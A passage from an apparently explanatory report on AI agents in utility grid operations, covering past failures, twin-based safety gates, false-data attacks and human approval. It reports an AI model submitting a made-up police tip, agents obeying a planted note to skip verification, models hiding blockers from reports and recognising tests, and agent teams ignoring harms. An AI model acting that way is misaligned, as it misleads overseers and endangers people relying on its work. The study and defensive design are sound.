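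Customer-hours also give no weight to a fault that doesn't interrupt anyone's supply. In the earlier example of a town with three supply lines, repairing the first line to fail scores zero, even though losing a second line before the repair could cause a power cut.

### The critical-customer lists in Texas

Utilities also use lists of critical customers in load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to protect the grid when power is short. Operators usually disconnect a whole circuit at a time, and each circuit may supply hundreds or thousands of customers. They try to spare circuits with a critical customer and rotate the outages among the others.

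In February 2021, incomplete lists made a power shortage in Texas worse during a severe winter storm. Early on 15 February, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, lost power plants so quickly that demand exceeded supply and the grid's frequency fell. At one point, operators had nine minutes to prevent about 17,000 megawatts of generation from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the whole ERCOT grid. The main investigation is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), by FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the US grid.

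ERCOT ordered utilities to shed as much as 20,000 megawatts of load. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the outages.

The utilities had no time to work out which customers were critical, so they used the lists they had. Under Texas rules, a gas company that wanted protection had to apply to its utility. Oncor, which serves the state's most productive oil and gas region, had only 35 gas facilities on its list when the storm began, according to The Texas Tribune's *Paperwork failures worsened Texas blackouts* (2021). When ERCOT ordered it to cut power, Oncor unknowingly cut off other facilities that supplied fuel to power plants. With less gas, the plants could generate less electricity, which deepened the shortage.

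Oncor added 168 gas facilities to its list by the end of the week. Correcting the list during the emergency was difficult because whenever a utility restored a gas site, it had to disconnect an equal amount of demand elsewhere.

Some gas companies told legislators they had not known the form existed. Others assumed they did not qualify, and some sites became critical only when other sites froze. The wording may also have discouraged companies from submitting it. One form excluded "field services", a term that FERC and NERC explain typically includes gas producers.

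According to a University of Texas report described in Government Technology, 67 facilities in the fuel supply chain lost power because they had signed up for a programme that pays customers to cut demand in an emergency.

The missing paperwork was not the main cause of the blackouts. Across Texas and the other affected states, freezing caused 44.2% of generator failures, which include reduced output and failed starts. Problems with gas supply caused 27.3%, and mechanical and electrical faults 21%. Weather accounted for 58% of the decline in gas production, and loss of electricity for 23.5%, or 21.5% in another passage of FERC and NERC's report. The share for loss of electricity includes sites that lost power because of the weather, and the investigators could not tell how much of it was due to load shedding.

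As a rough estimate, loss of electricity at gas sites would explain about 6% of all generator failures (0.273 × 0.235), if generator failures from gas shortages had the same mix of causes as the fall in gas production. Unlisted gas sites would account for an unknown part of that 6%. The figure is an average over nearly two weeks and several states, so the effect may have been larger in Texas during the worst hours.

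The timing also suggests that load shedding played a limited role. Of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel supply problems, 60% had failed or lost output by 14 February, before any load shedding. The investigators' figures do not support as strong a claim as Christi Craddick, who chaired the state's oil and gas regulator, made to lawmakers. She said that the industry could have avoided any problems with frozen equipment if production sites had kept their power.

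Texas revised the form in March 2021 to cover gas production and processing, and a law passed that June told regulators to write rules for designating gas facilities as critical. But a longer list means longer outages for everyone not on it. Suppose a utility has 100 equal circuits and must keep 20 disconnected. If it protects 40, the other 60 take turns and each is off for 8 hours a day. If it protects 60, each of the other 40 is off for 12 hours. If it protects 80, the other 20 stay off all day. Utilities in the ERCOT area also had to reserve at least 25% of demand for automatic disconnection as a last defence, which left even fewer circuits to rotate.

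An agent that processes applications for critical status could repeat the Texas mistake while following its instructions, by classifying a gas producer as a field service and rejecting its application. It could also help prevent such mistakes by comparing the utility's customer records with public records of gas sites and flagging sites that have never applied. Either effect might not appear until the next emergency, perhaps years later. A utility should therefore review its list of critical customers with gas companies and power plants before each winter, and include the list in load-shedding drills.

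### The London ambulance failure of 1992

A dispatch queue changes by the minute, much faster than a list of critical customers, and the software managing it needs the location of every crew. On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began relying on a computer system to choose which ambulance to send to each call. The software was conventional and controlled only the assignments, while people still drove the ambulances and treated the patients. The Independent described 48 hours of chaos in which the service lost some calls, sent several ambulances to a single incident, and left other callers waiting for hours.

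The official *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (South West Thames Regional Health Authority, 1993) concluded that the computer had not failed technically on those two days. Overall it did what its designers had intended, but the design had fatal flaws. The system needed near-perfect information on every vehicle's location and status, and the project team had not appreciated what would happen without it.

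Incomplete data gave staff more warning messages to deal with and more calls to follow up. People who were still waiting for an ambulance rang again, and the service did not recognise many of these calls as duplicates. The inquiry found that the number of real emergencies was not exceptional and that most of the increase in calls came from duplicates and people calling back about delays. These extra calls lengthened the queue and delayed ambulances further.

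Managers had also made it harder for staff to correct the computer. They had decided to use only its assignments that day, which the inquiry called "a high risk move". They had also rearranged the control room and left staff without paper backup, which made it harder for them to work with the colleagues who had previously helped them solve problems. On 4 November a minor programming error crashed the system. The backup system did not take over because nobody had tested it adequately, and operators went back to pen and paper.

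Besides the assignment software, the causes included incomplete staff training, an overloaded communications network, and too few people answering emergency calls. The inquiry also noted that no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a patient's death.

Repair crews can cause the same kind of problem by reporting finished jobs late. The dispatch software then treats them as busy and sends a crew from further away. Customers call again when their promised restoration time passes, and an agent that logged each call as a new fault would fill the queue with repeats. Grouping calls by transformer prevents many of these repeats. Most power cuts are also less urgent than a medical emergency. Still, a utility that lets an agent assign crews needs enough dispatchers who can do the job by hand, and they should practise with the agent switched off.

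### The false police tip in Philadelphia

False entries can also come from someone else's agent. On 18 July 2026, during a test by Anthropic, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a category for cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact.

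The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the company's report, lists the model's instructions. They barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description of a perpetrator.

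Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". The company has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

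The case shows that an agent can put a false entry into another organisation's queue through a public form, without an account there, and that both the sender and the recipient may fail to notice it for weeks. It does not show that a false entry would get a police officer or a repair crew sent out, because nobody acted on this one. It is also weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use, since Anthropic had told the model to make up tasks on random websites. It does not prove that spam filters are a dependable defence either, because a filter that stops one false tip may miss another or discard a true one.

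Utilities also take reports from the public, and customers may increasingly ask AI assistants to file them. A utility can limit what its own agents submit, but not what its customers' agents submit. If someone reports a power cut, the utility can often check the meter at that address. It will usually send someone to a reported downed wire, because a wire can be live and dangerous while every nearby meter looks normal. If the crew in the earlier example had first spent an hour on a mistaken report of this kind, both repairs would have finished an hour later, adding 2,100 customer-hours, and the pumping station would have had no power for five hours.

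## Checking a recommendation before it is carried out

Software can catch some of an agent's mistakes by calculating how a recommended action would affect the grid before anyone carries it out. The calculation needs up-to-date information about the grid. On 14 August 2003, control-room staff in the American Midwest worked with outdated information for most of an afternoon before about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

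### The 2003 blackout

The blackout began in Ohio on the network of FirstEnergy, a utility whose reliability coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO). According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, MISO's software normally calculated a new state estimate every five minutes. At about 12:15 p.m. the estimate stopped matching the measurements, because the software still counted a line as in service after it had gone out. Nobody had yet set up the automatic link that would have updated the line's status.

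An analyst switched off the five-minute timer to investigate, corrected the line's status and had a good estimate by 1 p.m. The analyst then forgot to switch the timer back on and went to lunch.

Staff noticed at about 2:40 p.m. By then a second line, in a neighbouring utility's area, had also tripped without the software registering it. An operator mistakenly told the engineer that this line was in service, so the engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the wrong model fit. The software was fully working again at 4:04 p.m., about two minutes before the cascade began.

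Separately, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m., and nobody in the control room realised it for over an hour. The control system was still collecting valid measurements, but the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. The company's computer staff restarted a failed server at 3:08 p.m. and saw that all its programs were running. The alarms still did not work, but the staff did not ask the control room about them. When a neighbouring utility, AEP, called to report that a shared line had briefly tripped, FirstEnergy's operator dismissed the information.

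MISO's first error was detectable because the estimate disagreed with the measurements. The 1 p.m. estimate had been correct when the analyst made it, so there was no such disagreement to show that it later became outdated. At 1:31 p.m. a 597-megawatt generating unit on Lake Erie shut down, and at 3:05 p.m. FirstEnergy lost a major line, after which the grid no longer met the N-1 rule. When the task force repeated its simulations with the generating unit still running, every overload above emergency limits disappeared. Anyone who tested an action that afternoon using the 1 p.m. estimate could therefore have concluded that the grid was secure.

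### How a network twin and a gate work

In the usual research design, the agent can propose an action but cannot carry it out. It writes the proposal in a fixed format that names the equipment and the change. A network twin (a computer model of the grid) applies the change to the latest state estimate and calculates the new flows and voltages. A gate (a check outside the agent) compares the results with the grid's limits. If all the results are within limits, the gate releases the action. Otherwise it blocks the action and shows a person which limit the action would break.

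*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an Argonne research system that is an early version of part of this design. The language model plans the analysis and explains the result, while conventional engineering software does every calculation and checks that the answer is consistent. A tutorial, *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), makes this a rule, under which a system should report a number only if trusted software produced it and it passed an explicit check. If the check fails, the system should report the failure instead of quietly repairing the answer. Practice is behind the theory. Al-Refai and colleagues list limited monitoring of agents while they run as a recurring gap in power systems and the three other engineering fields they surveyed.

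Some gates check whether an agent is allowed to act but don't predict the action's physical effect. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tested one on a model of the Greek transmission network. The gate let the language model use only approved tools, limited the number of steps, required an operator's approval for any action with side effects, and filled in every number from the calculation results. These rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models. When the researchers removed the gate, the one model they retested acted without approval in all 45 runs that required it.

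However, a proposal can obey every rule and still be wrong. In three of 60 approval tasks, the model named one line when the request had named two, and the gate passed the proposal on for approval. In 11 of 310 analysis runs, the model chose the wrong tool, data or date, so it reported genuine figures that didn't answer the question, such as a generation forecast when the question was about demand.

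### The TwinGridShield experiment

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, tests a gate that does predict physical effects. If x is the estimated state of the grid, a is the proposed action, f(x, a) is the state the twin predicts after the action, and S is the set of states within limits, the release rule is

release a only if a is a valid command and f(x, a) is in S

A state is in S if all parts of the network are still connected, no line carries more than its rating, every generator is within its range, and load shedding stays within set limits. The agent can propose only to change a generator's output, open a line, shed load or do nothing.

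Rafy proves that this gate never releases an action that breaks one of these limits, given three assumptions: every command passes through the gate, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the twin exactly predicts the quantities the limits cover. A utility can largely ensure the first two by controlling access to the equipment. The third is much harder to ensure because it depends on every measurement and record the twin uses.

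The test used a standard 14-bus network (a bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect). The proposals came from a program that picked actions at random, not from a language model. In 500 trials simulating an agent under attack, Rafy set the program to pick an unsafe action 84% of the time, and it produced 421 unsafe proposals. A check of the format alone let through all 421, a filter for suspicious wording let through 210, and TwinGridShield let through none.

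This shows that the software applies its rule correctly, but it is weak evidence of safety on a real grid, because Rafy used the same model to label actions as unsafe and to check them. In a more informative second experiment, Rafy left the gate's model unchanged, altered the simulated grid, and counted how many truly unsafe actions the gate accepted.

| Size of the error | Unsafe actions accepted when load measurements are wrong by up to this much | Unsafe actions accepted when true line ratings are this far below the model's |
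| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The load errors were random, so some cancelled out, but the rating errors all made lines look stronger than they were. For example, if a line is recorded at 125 megawatts but its true rating is 100, the gate will release an action that puts 115 megawatts on it. Ratings come from asset records, so an agent with permission to edit those records can weaken a gate it has no access to. This affects every proposal the gate checks, including those from human staff.

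The limits also apply only to the grid as the action would leave it, without checking whether it could withstand a further failure. In the earlier example of a town with three supply lines, a gate with these limits would let the utility take one line out of service because the other two would stay within their ratings, even though this breaks the N-1 rule. To catch this, the utility would also have to simulate losing each remaining element. Rafy lists such analysis as future work, along with voltage limits, outdated records of which lines are connected, and harmful sequences of individually safe steps.

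### Errors that one agent passes to another

Utilities may also run several agents in a chain, each treating the previous one's output as fact. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) simulated such a chain on a rural network. One program forecast demand and renewable output, a second estimated voltages, and a small language model set the batteries and limited wind and solar output. The researchers inserted errors such as wrong units, swapped locations and outdated messages. GridAnchor compared each agent's figures with measurements and a simplified grid model, and corrected unsafe actions before they took effect.

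Without protection, 0.07% of the simulated voltages were outside the permitted range. GridAnchor reduced this to zero over 16 test days, but a simpler check with a network twin did almost as well, at 0.0002%. Of the 257 errors inserted into the forecasts and voltage estimates, only three led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from the language model's own errors, which is a reason to place the gate directly after the agent that proposes the action.

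Old messages were the hardest to detect. GridAnchor scored 0.22 on them, on a scale where 1 is perfect, because data that was once right, as at MISO in 2003, can still be consistent with itself. A check that recomputed the figures with separately trained models scored above 0.93. A gate could catch many such cases more simply by rejecting any estimate more than a few minutes old, provided the time stamp comes from the measuring equipment and not from the agent.

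### When the agent and the gate use the same false data

The measurements in Bahi and Masrur's simulation were accurate apart from ordinary noise. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, examines what happens when measurements are false. An agent and a gate that use the same false data will agree, but their agreement is no evidence that the action is safe.

Xia simulated a 123-bus distribution network with 26 solar installations. Each of the 1,654 requests was to let some of the installations export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. The upper limit was 1.05 times the normal voltage, or 126 volts on a 120-volt supply. Neither the agent nor the gate had access to the true grid, but Xia could use it to tell which approvals were actually unsafe. Xia deliberately made the test difficult by using only requests that would have left the highest voltage close to the limit.

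An ordinary gate combined a digital twin of the network with standard tests for bad measurements. Using data that had not been tampered with, it approved 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected 3% of the safe ones. When Xia then simulated an attacker who controlled the data that the solar installations reported, the same gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests.

Xia's alternative uses readings from customers' electricity meters, which reach the utility by a separate route. The gate selects up to four meters where the twin predicts the largest rise in voltage, and it adds the predicted rise to each meter's reading. Suppose false data have lowered the estimated voltage at one house:

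| Source of the starting voltage | Starting voltage | Predicted rise | Predicted result | Decision with a limit of 1.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State estimate | 1.030 | 0.015 | 1.045 | Release |
| Meter reading | 1.040 | 0.015 | 1.055 | Reject |

If the request passes, the gate allows a quarter or half of the increase and compares the change at the meters with the prediction before releasing the rest. With both steps, the gate approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests under the same attack.

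The gate also rejected 22% of the safe requests when nobody had tampered with the data, mainly because meters are slightly inaccurate. If the true voltage is 1.033, a rise of 0.015 gives a safe 1.048. A meter that reads 0.3% too high shows 1.036, so the predicted result becomes 1.051, which is above the limit, and the gate rejects the request. With the meter check alone, the gate rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% below it. A utility could therefore use this check only for close cases.

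A stricter limit was a poor substitute. When Xia made the ordinary gate keep voltages 1% below the limit, the gate rejected every safe request in the test and still approved 22% of the unsafe ones. Asking the solar installations for their readings again was no better, because the attacker could resend the same false values.

How the gate used the meter readings also mattered. When Xia fed them into the state estimate with all the other data, the false measurements outweighed them. With both methods tuned to reject the same share of safe requests, the gate that relied on the improved estimate approved 32% of the unsafe ones, while the gate that used the readings directly approved 8%. FirstEnergy's operator had a similar choice in 2003. AEP's report came from equipment at AEP's end of the line and was correct, but the operator gave more weight to a system whose alarms had failed.

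The improved estimate approved fewer unsafe requests than the direct check when the solar equipment's settings differed from the records. A version that gave less weight to all the solar data also did better when the attacker controlled only one company's installations. But whoever sets those weights has to know in advance which data to distrust.

### Adapted attacks and wrong records

Xia next tested 143 new unsafe requests, letting the attacker tailor the false data to each gate. The independent gate at first approved 87% of them, because the attacker could distort both the starting voltage and the predicted rise. Xia then changed the calculation to use the settings the operator had ordered instead of the output the solar installations reported, and unsafe approvals fell to 20%. The gate that fed the meter readings into the state estimate approved 78%. The simulated attacker had only 18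 options for each request, so an attacker with more options might do better.

This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. Distribution circuits usually have up to three live conductors, called phases, and a house or small solar installation often connects to just one. If the records give the wrong phase for a solar installation, the twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong conductor. When the records contained such errors, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the independent gate approved 12%. The meters helped less here because the gate looks up each meter's phase in the same records. Increasing the export in stages helped because it tests how the real grid responds.

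This result is more directly relevant to business systems than the attacks are. An agent that tidies asset records could record an installation on the wrong phase, and that mistake would then make both the twin and the gate's reading of the meters inaccurate. The gate's designer therefore has to trace where each input comes from and whether the agent can edit it. That requires a record of the data each agent used, and an expert quoted by Wilden said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read.

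The 95% and 3.1% figures do not estimate how often gates would fail in practice, because Xia chose requests near the limit, gave the attacker detailed knowledge of the operator's model, and tested one network under steady conditions. The comparison between gates is more reliable, because Xia tested them all on the same requests and gave those that used meters the same readings. Meter readings can take minutes to arrive when requested, so gates that need them suit a planned increase in solar export better than an emergency like the one at E.ON in 2006.

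### Whether agents check for themselves

In November 2026 Xia also gave such requests to three versions of Anthropic's Claude. The agents could read the state estimate, run the network twin and read up to 12 customer meters, but they were not required to use the meters. Xia had expected the agents to fail as the ordinary gate did, because they saw the same false estimate.

The agents read meters in 89% to 100% of the runs without a gate. When the readings differed from the estimate, they reduced, rejected or escalated the request. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false data broke the voltage limit. In the same cases, a simple program that relied on the estimate approved every unsafe request.

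These checks sometimes failed, however. Xia added a note, supposedly from a company that manages solar installations, saying that verification was not required. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, then approved two of 29 unsafe requests in full without reading a meter. Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading 12 meters in the wrong places, and Opus 5.5 approved none. Wrong phase records led to four violations by Haiku and one by Sonnet in 23 unsafe requests. With written instructions on how to check, the counts were one for Haiku, four for Sonnet and two for Opus. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

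Xia's independent gate, applied to the agents' decisions, removed all the violations that the note had caused and left one caused by the wrong phase records. The gate added little to the agents' caution, which was already holding back solar power. In safe cases, the agents released only 68% to 76% of the requested solar power, while the simple program combined with the gate released 96%.

In a final experiment, Xia offered Haiku and Sonnet the gate itself as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making the check compulsory did not reduce violations. In 164 unsafe cases, Haiku committed 10 violations when the check was voluntary and 12 when it was compulsory, while Sonnet committed 11 and 14. Nearly all of these violations occurred in cases where the phase records were wrong and the gate had given its approval. By contrast, the compulsory gate stopped all 72 violations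 by a program that never requested a check.

A compulsory gate is therefore most valuable when an agent skips the check. A utility cannot rule that out by watching the agent behave well for a few months. Improving the gate's data would prevent more of the remaining violations than stricter enforcement would. But the trials covered one family of models and only 50 cases for each condition, and the attackers in them did not adapt to what the agents checked.

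A utility may be able to test its own agent in a government test environment. In July, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, a system for testing language models and agents in simulated power and control environments. It extends Mjölnir, a testbed for measuring how well AI models withstand attacks, which the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced in April.

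Stormbreaker lets users change one part of a setup at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the environment, and measure the effect. It can also make a task harder step by step until the agent fails. A utility could use the first method to compare the decisions an agent makes from fresh state estimates with those it makes from outdated ones, and the second to find how large an error in the records has to be before the agent approves an unsafe action. The announcement contains no test results, so Stormbreaker's value to utilities is unproven.

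### Outputs that these gates do not examine

All the physical gates described here check actions that change the grid soon after someone carries them out. Many outputs of an agent in a business system do not change flows or voltages when the agent produces them, so the twin has nothing to calculate.

| What the agent produces | Immediate effect in the network twin | What could reveal a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
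| A proposal to open a line now | Flows and voltages change | The twin, if its data are right |
| A new hour for a planned outage | None | A study of the grid at the new hour |
| A wrong line rating in the asset records | The gate applies the wrong limit | The original design document or an inspection |
| A low priority for breaker maintenance | None | Test results and the date of the last service |
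| A later date for trimming trees | None | A measurement of the gap between trees and line |
| A work order with a missing step | None | The technicians who maintain the equipment |

In the hour before the 2003 blackout cascaded, three of FirstEnergy's major lines failed because they touched trees that had grown too tall. The lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so a network twin with perfect data would have shown all three within their limits. It has no information about trees. If an agent had postponed the trimming a year earlier, none of these gates would have checked that decision.

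The same is true when the agent in the earlier example wrongly defers maintenance on 20 breakers. Failures become more likely over the year, but tonight's flows and voltages don't change. TwinGridShield has no command for deferring maintenance. The closest is doing nothing, which it allows whenever the grid is currently within limits.

A utility could instead use the simulations its planners already run of what would happen if a breaker failed to open during a fault. From these it could list the breakers whose failure would cause the most damage, and set the scheduling software to block any deferral of work on them unless an engineer agrees. The software could also reject a deferral if work on the breaker is already overdue or if crews have postponed work on a neighbouring breaker. These rules would limit the effect of a single mistaken ranking, though they would not show whether a particular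 breaker is about to fail.

Such a gate would still need evidence that the agent cannot change. If it reads the last service date from a field the agent can edit, one wrong entry could make an overdue breaker look recently serviced, and both the agent and the gate would then accept deferring its maintenance. The gate should take the date from the crew's signed completion report instead.

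## Relying on people to approve recommendations

Utilities usually rely on a person to approve an agent's output when software cannot calculate whether it is safe, as with a postponed tree-trimming job or a missing step in a work order. Khuhro reports that reviewers at CAISO, where operators make the final decision, can always see the evidence behind Genie's recommendations. The number of mistakes approvers catch depends on the conditions they work in.

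### What an approver needs

Time is the easiest condition to measure. If RC West's analysts spent all of their roughly 40 hours of daily review on the 700 or so new requests, each request would get about 3.4 minutes (40 × 60 ÷ 700). That is enough to compare dates but not to run a new grid study. Requests to CAISO peak in spring and autumn, according to Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, so reviewers have less time per request then unless CAISO adds staff.

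An approver should know the work well enough to do it without the agent. Singhvi of EPRI told the 2026 panel that operators now face more data and more scenarios, often with less experience of unusual conditions. An agent that takes over routine reviews could make this lack of experience worse, because new staff would get less practice.

The approver also needs at least one source of information that the agent neither wrote nor selected. For the worn switch, this could be a photograph of the new switch's nameplate or a call to the technician. Someone who reads only the agent's summary can check it for consistency but can't tell whether it is true.

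People with formal authority to refuse an AI agent's recommendations also need to be able to use it in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If a planner can accept a work order with one click but has to write a justification to refuse it, they will probably let more mistakes through.

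Finally, the approver has to see what the agent left out, such as documents it could not find, options it rejected and requests it did not flag. This information also has to appear where the approver will look, unlike the overload warning that nobody was watching before the 2011 blackout.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. People with this bias may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or act on wrong advice.

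Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured the first kind of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that announced most but not all of the important events. When the aid missed an event, students using it failed to respond 41% of the time, while students without it missed 3% of the same events, although both groups had accurate gauges.

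In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
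| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right.

Other research suggests that automation bias is weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check carefully, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing tasks from their own work showed much weaker bias or none. Utility reviewers are experts too, but someone who has to approve hundreds of similar items a day may come to check no more carefully than the online workers did.

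Training may also help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public and finds the cadets less prone to automation bias. It attributes the difference to training and habituation, but the academy also selects its students, so training may explain only part of it. Grid operators also train for rare emergencies, which makes them more like the cadets than like the public.

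*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed. In a related experiment from 2024, Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their overall accuracy, but wrong advice also led them to abandon correct first estimates, at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

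Advice from AI often helps people, even when it causes some new errors. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. An approver can therefore make results worse if the agent is more accurate than the approver. A utility can check whether this is happening by testing the agent alone, the reviewers alone and both together on the same past cases.

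None of these experiments tested grid operators, so a utility cannot use their percentages as its own error rate. A radiologist who doubts the AI can look at the X-ray again, but an outage reviewer may have only a record of equipment many miles away.

### Three hundred recommendations a day

A small error rate can still leave many mistakes when an agent produces a lot of work. Suppose a utility's agent makes 300 recommendations a day, 1% of them are wrong, and the approver catches 80% of the wrong ones. The number that get through is

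300 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.6 a day, or about 219 a year

Most of these 219 would probably do no harm, because a later check would stop them or the grid would have enough spare capacity. But the utility could not assume that all of them were harmless.

The approver will also stop some good recommendations. If the approver wrongly refuses 5% of the 297 correct ones, there would be about 15 mistaken refusals a day and 2.4 justified ones, so about six out of seven refusals would be mistaken. A manager who saw only the delays might press the approver to refuse less often, which would lower the catch rate.

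The 80% figure may be too optimistic, because people are worse at finding rare errors than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Searching pictures is a different task from reading work orders, but if an approver caught 80% of errors in a training session full of mistakes and only 70% in daily work, the number missed would rise from 219 to about 329 a year.

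### When the approver relies on the same wrong record

The calculation also assumes that the approver could have noticed every error. In the earlier example, the asset record lists a line's capacity as 125 megawatts when it can carry only 100. A careful approver would check that record and approve an outage that put 115 megawatts on the line. More time or experience would not change the decision.

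Let s be the share of wrong recommendations that come from a record the approver also trusts. If the approver catches none of those and 80% of the rest, the number missed each day is

3 × [0.2 × (1 − s) + s]

| Share of errors from a shared wrong record | Missed per day | Missed per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6 | 219 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 438 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 657 |
| All | 3.0 | 1,095 |

At 25%, even an approver who caught every visible error would miss about 274 a year, more than the 219 in the original calculation. A utility in that position would gain more from correcting its records or giving the approver a second source of information than from training the approver to concentrate harder.

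The utility probably doesn't know its value of s, but it can estimate it by checking a sample of approved recommendations against the equipment itself. Checking them against the asset record again would repeat the error.

### Obstacles that agents leave out

An approver may also lack information because the agent did not report a problem it met. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which look for behaviour that developers or users would not want, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls one of these tests "Blocker Deception".

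An agent preparing the work order for the worn switch might fail to find the relay drawing and use one from a similar substation instead. If the agent doesn't tell the approver about the substitution, the approver has no reason to call the relay engineer.

This is good evidence that a newer model can be better in most respects but worse at reporting obstacles. It does not show how often a model would fail to report obstacles in utility work, because OpenAI did not test outage reviews or switching orders, and a utility's supplier may use a different model. Laboratory scores could also understate the problem, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

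OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A utility could add similar instructions, but for failed searches it would be more dependable to have the software that runs the searches record each failure and attach the list to the recommendation without going through the agent. The approver would then see that the search for the relay drawing found nothing, even if the agent didn't mention it. The list would not show documents the agent never searched for, so the utility also needs its own list of the documents each type of job requires.

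### Teams of agents that leave problems to each other

Utilities may divide a job among several agents, as CAISO already does with Genie. One might draft the work order, another book the outage and a third choose the crew. An approver could reasonably assume that the agents have checked each other's work.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of AI agents behave as safely as one agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose. In some runs a single agent wrote the whole program, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.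 The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program missed about 17 more of the test set's 28 patients with sepsis than the single agent's program did, a gap of 59 percentage points. With two less capable models, the gaps were only 1 and 5 points. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A utility therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

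Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they found that it missed sick patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points.

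Another AI model classified these behaviours from the transcripts. It had access to each run's final result, which may have influenced its classifications. The researchers required it to quote evidence for every behaviour it recorded. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well on the news task.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole program. The most reliable remedy was both to have the manager write a document of safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coding agent the safety lead, responsible for the finished product and free to change any part of it.

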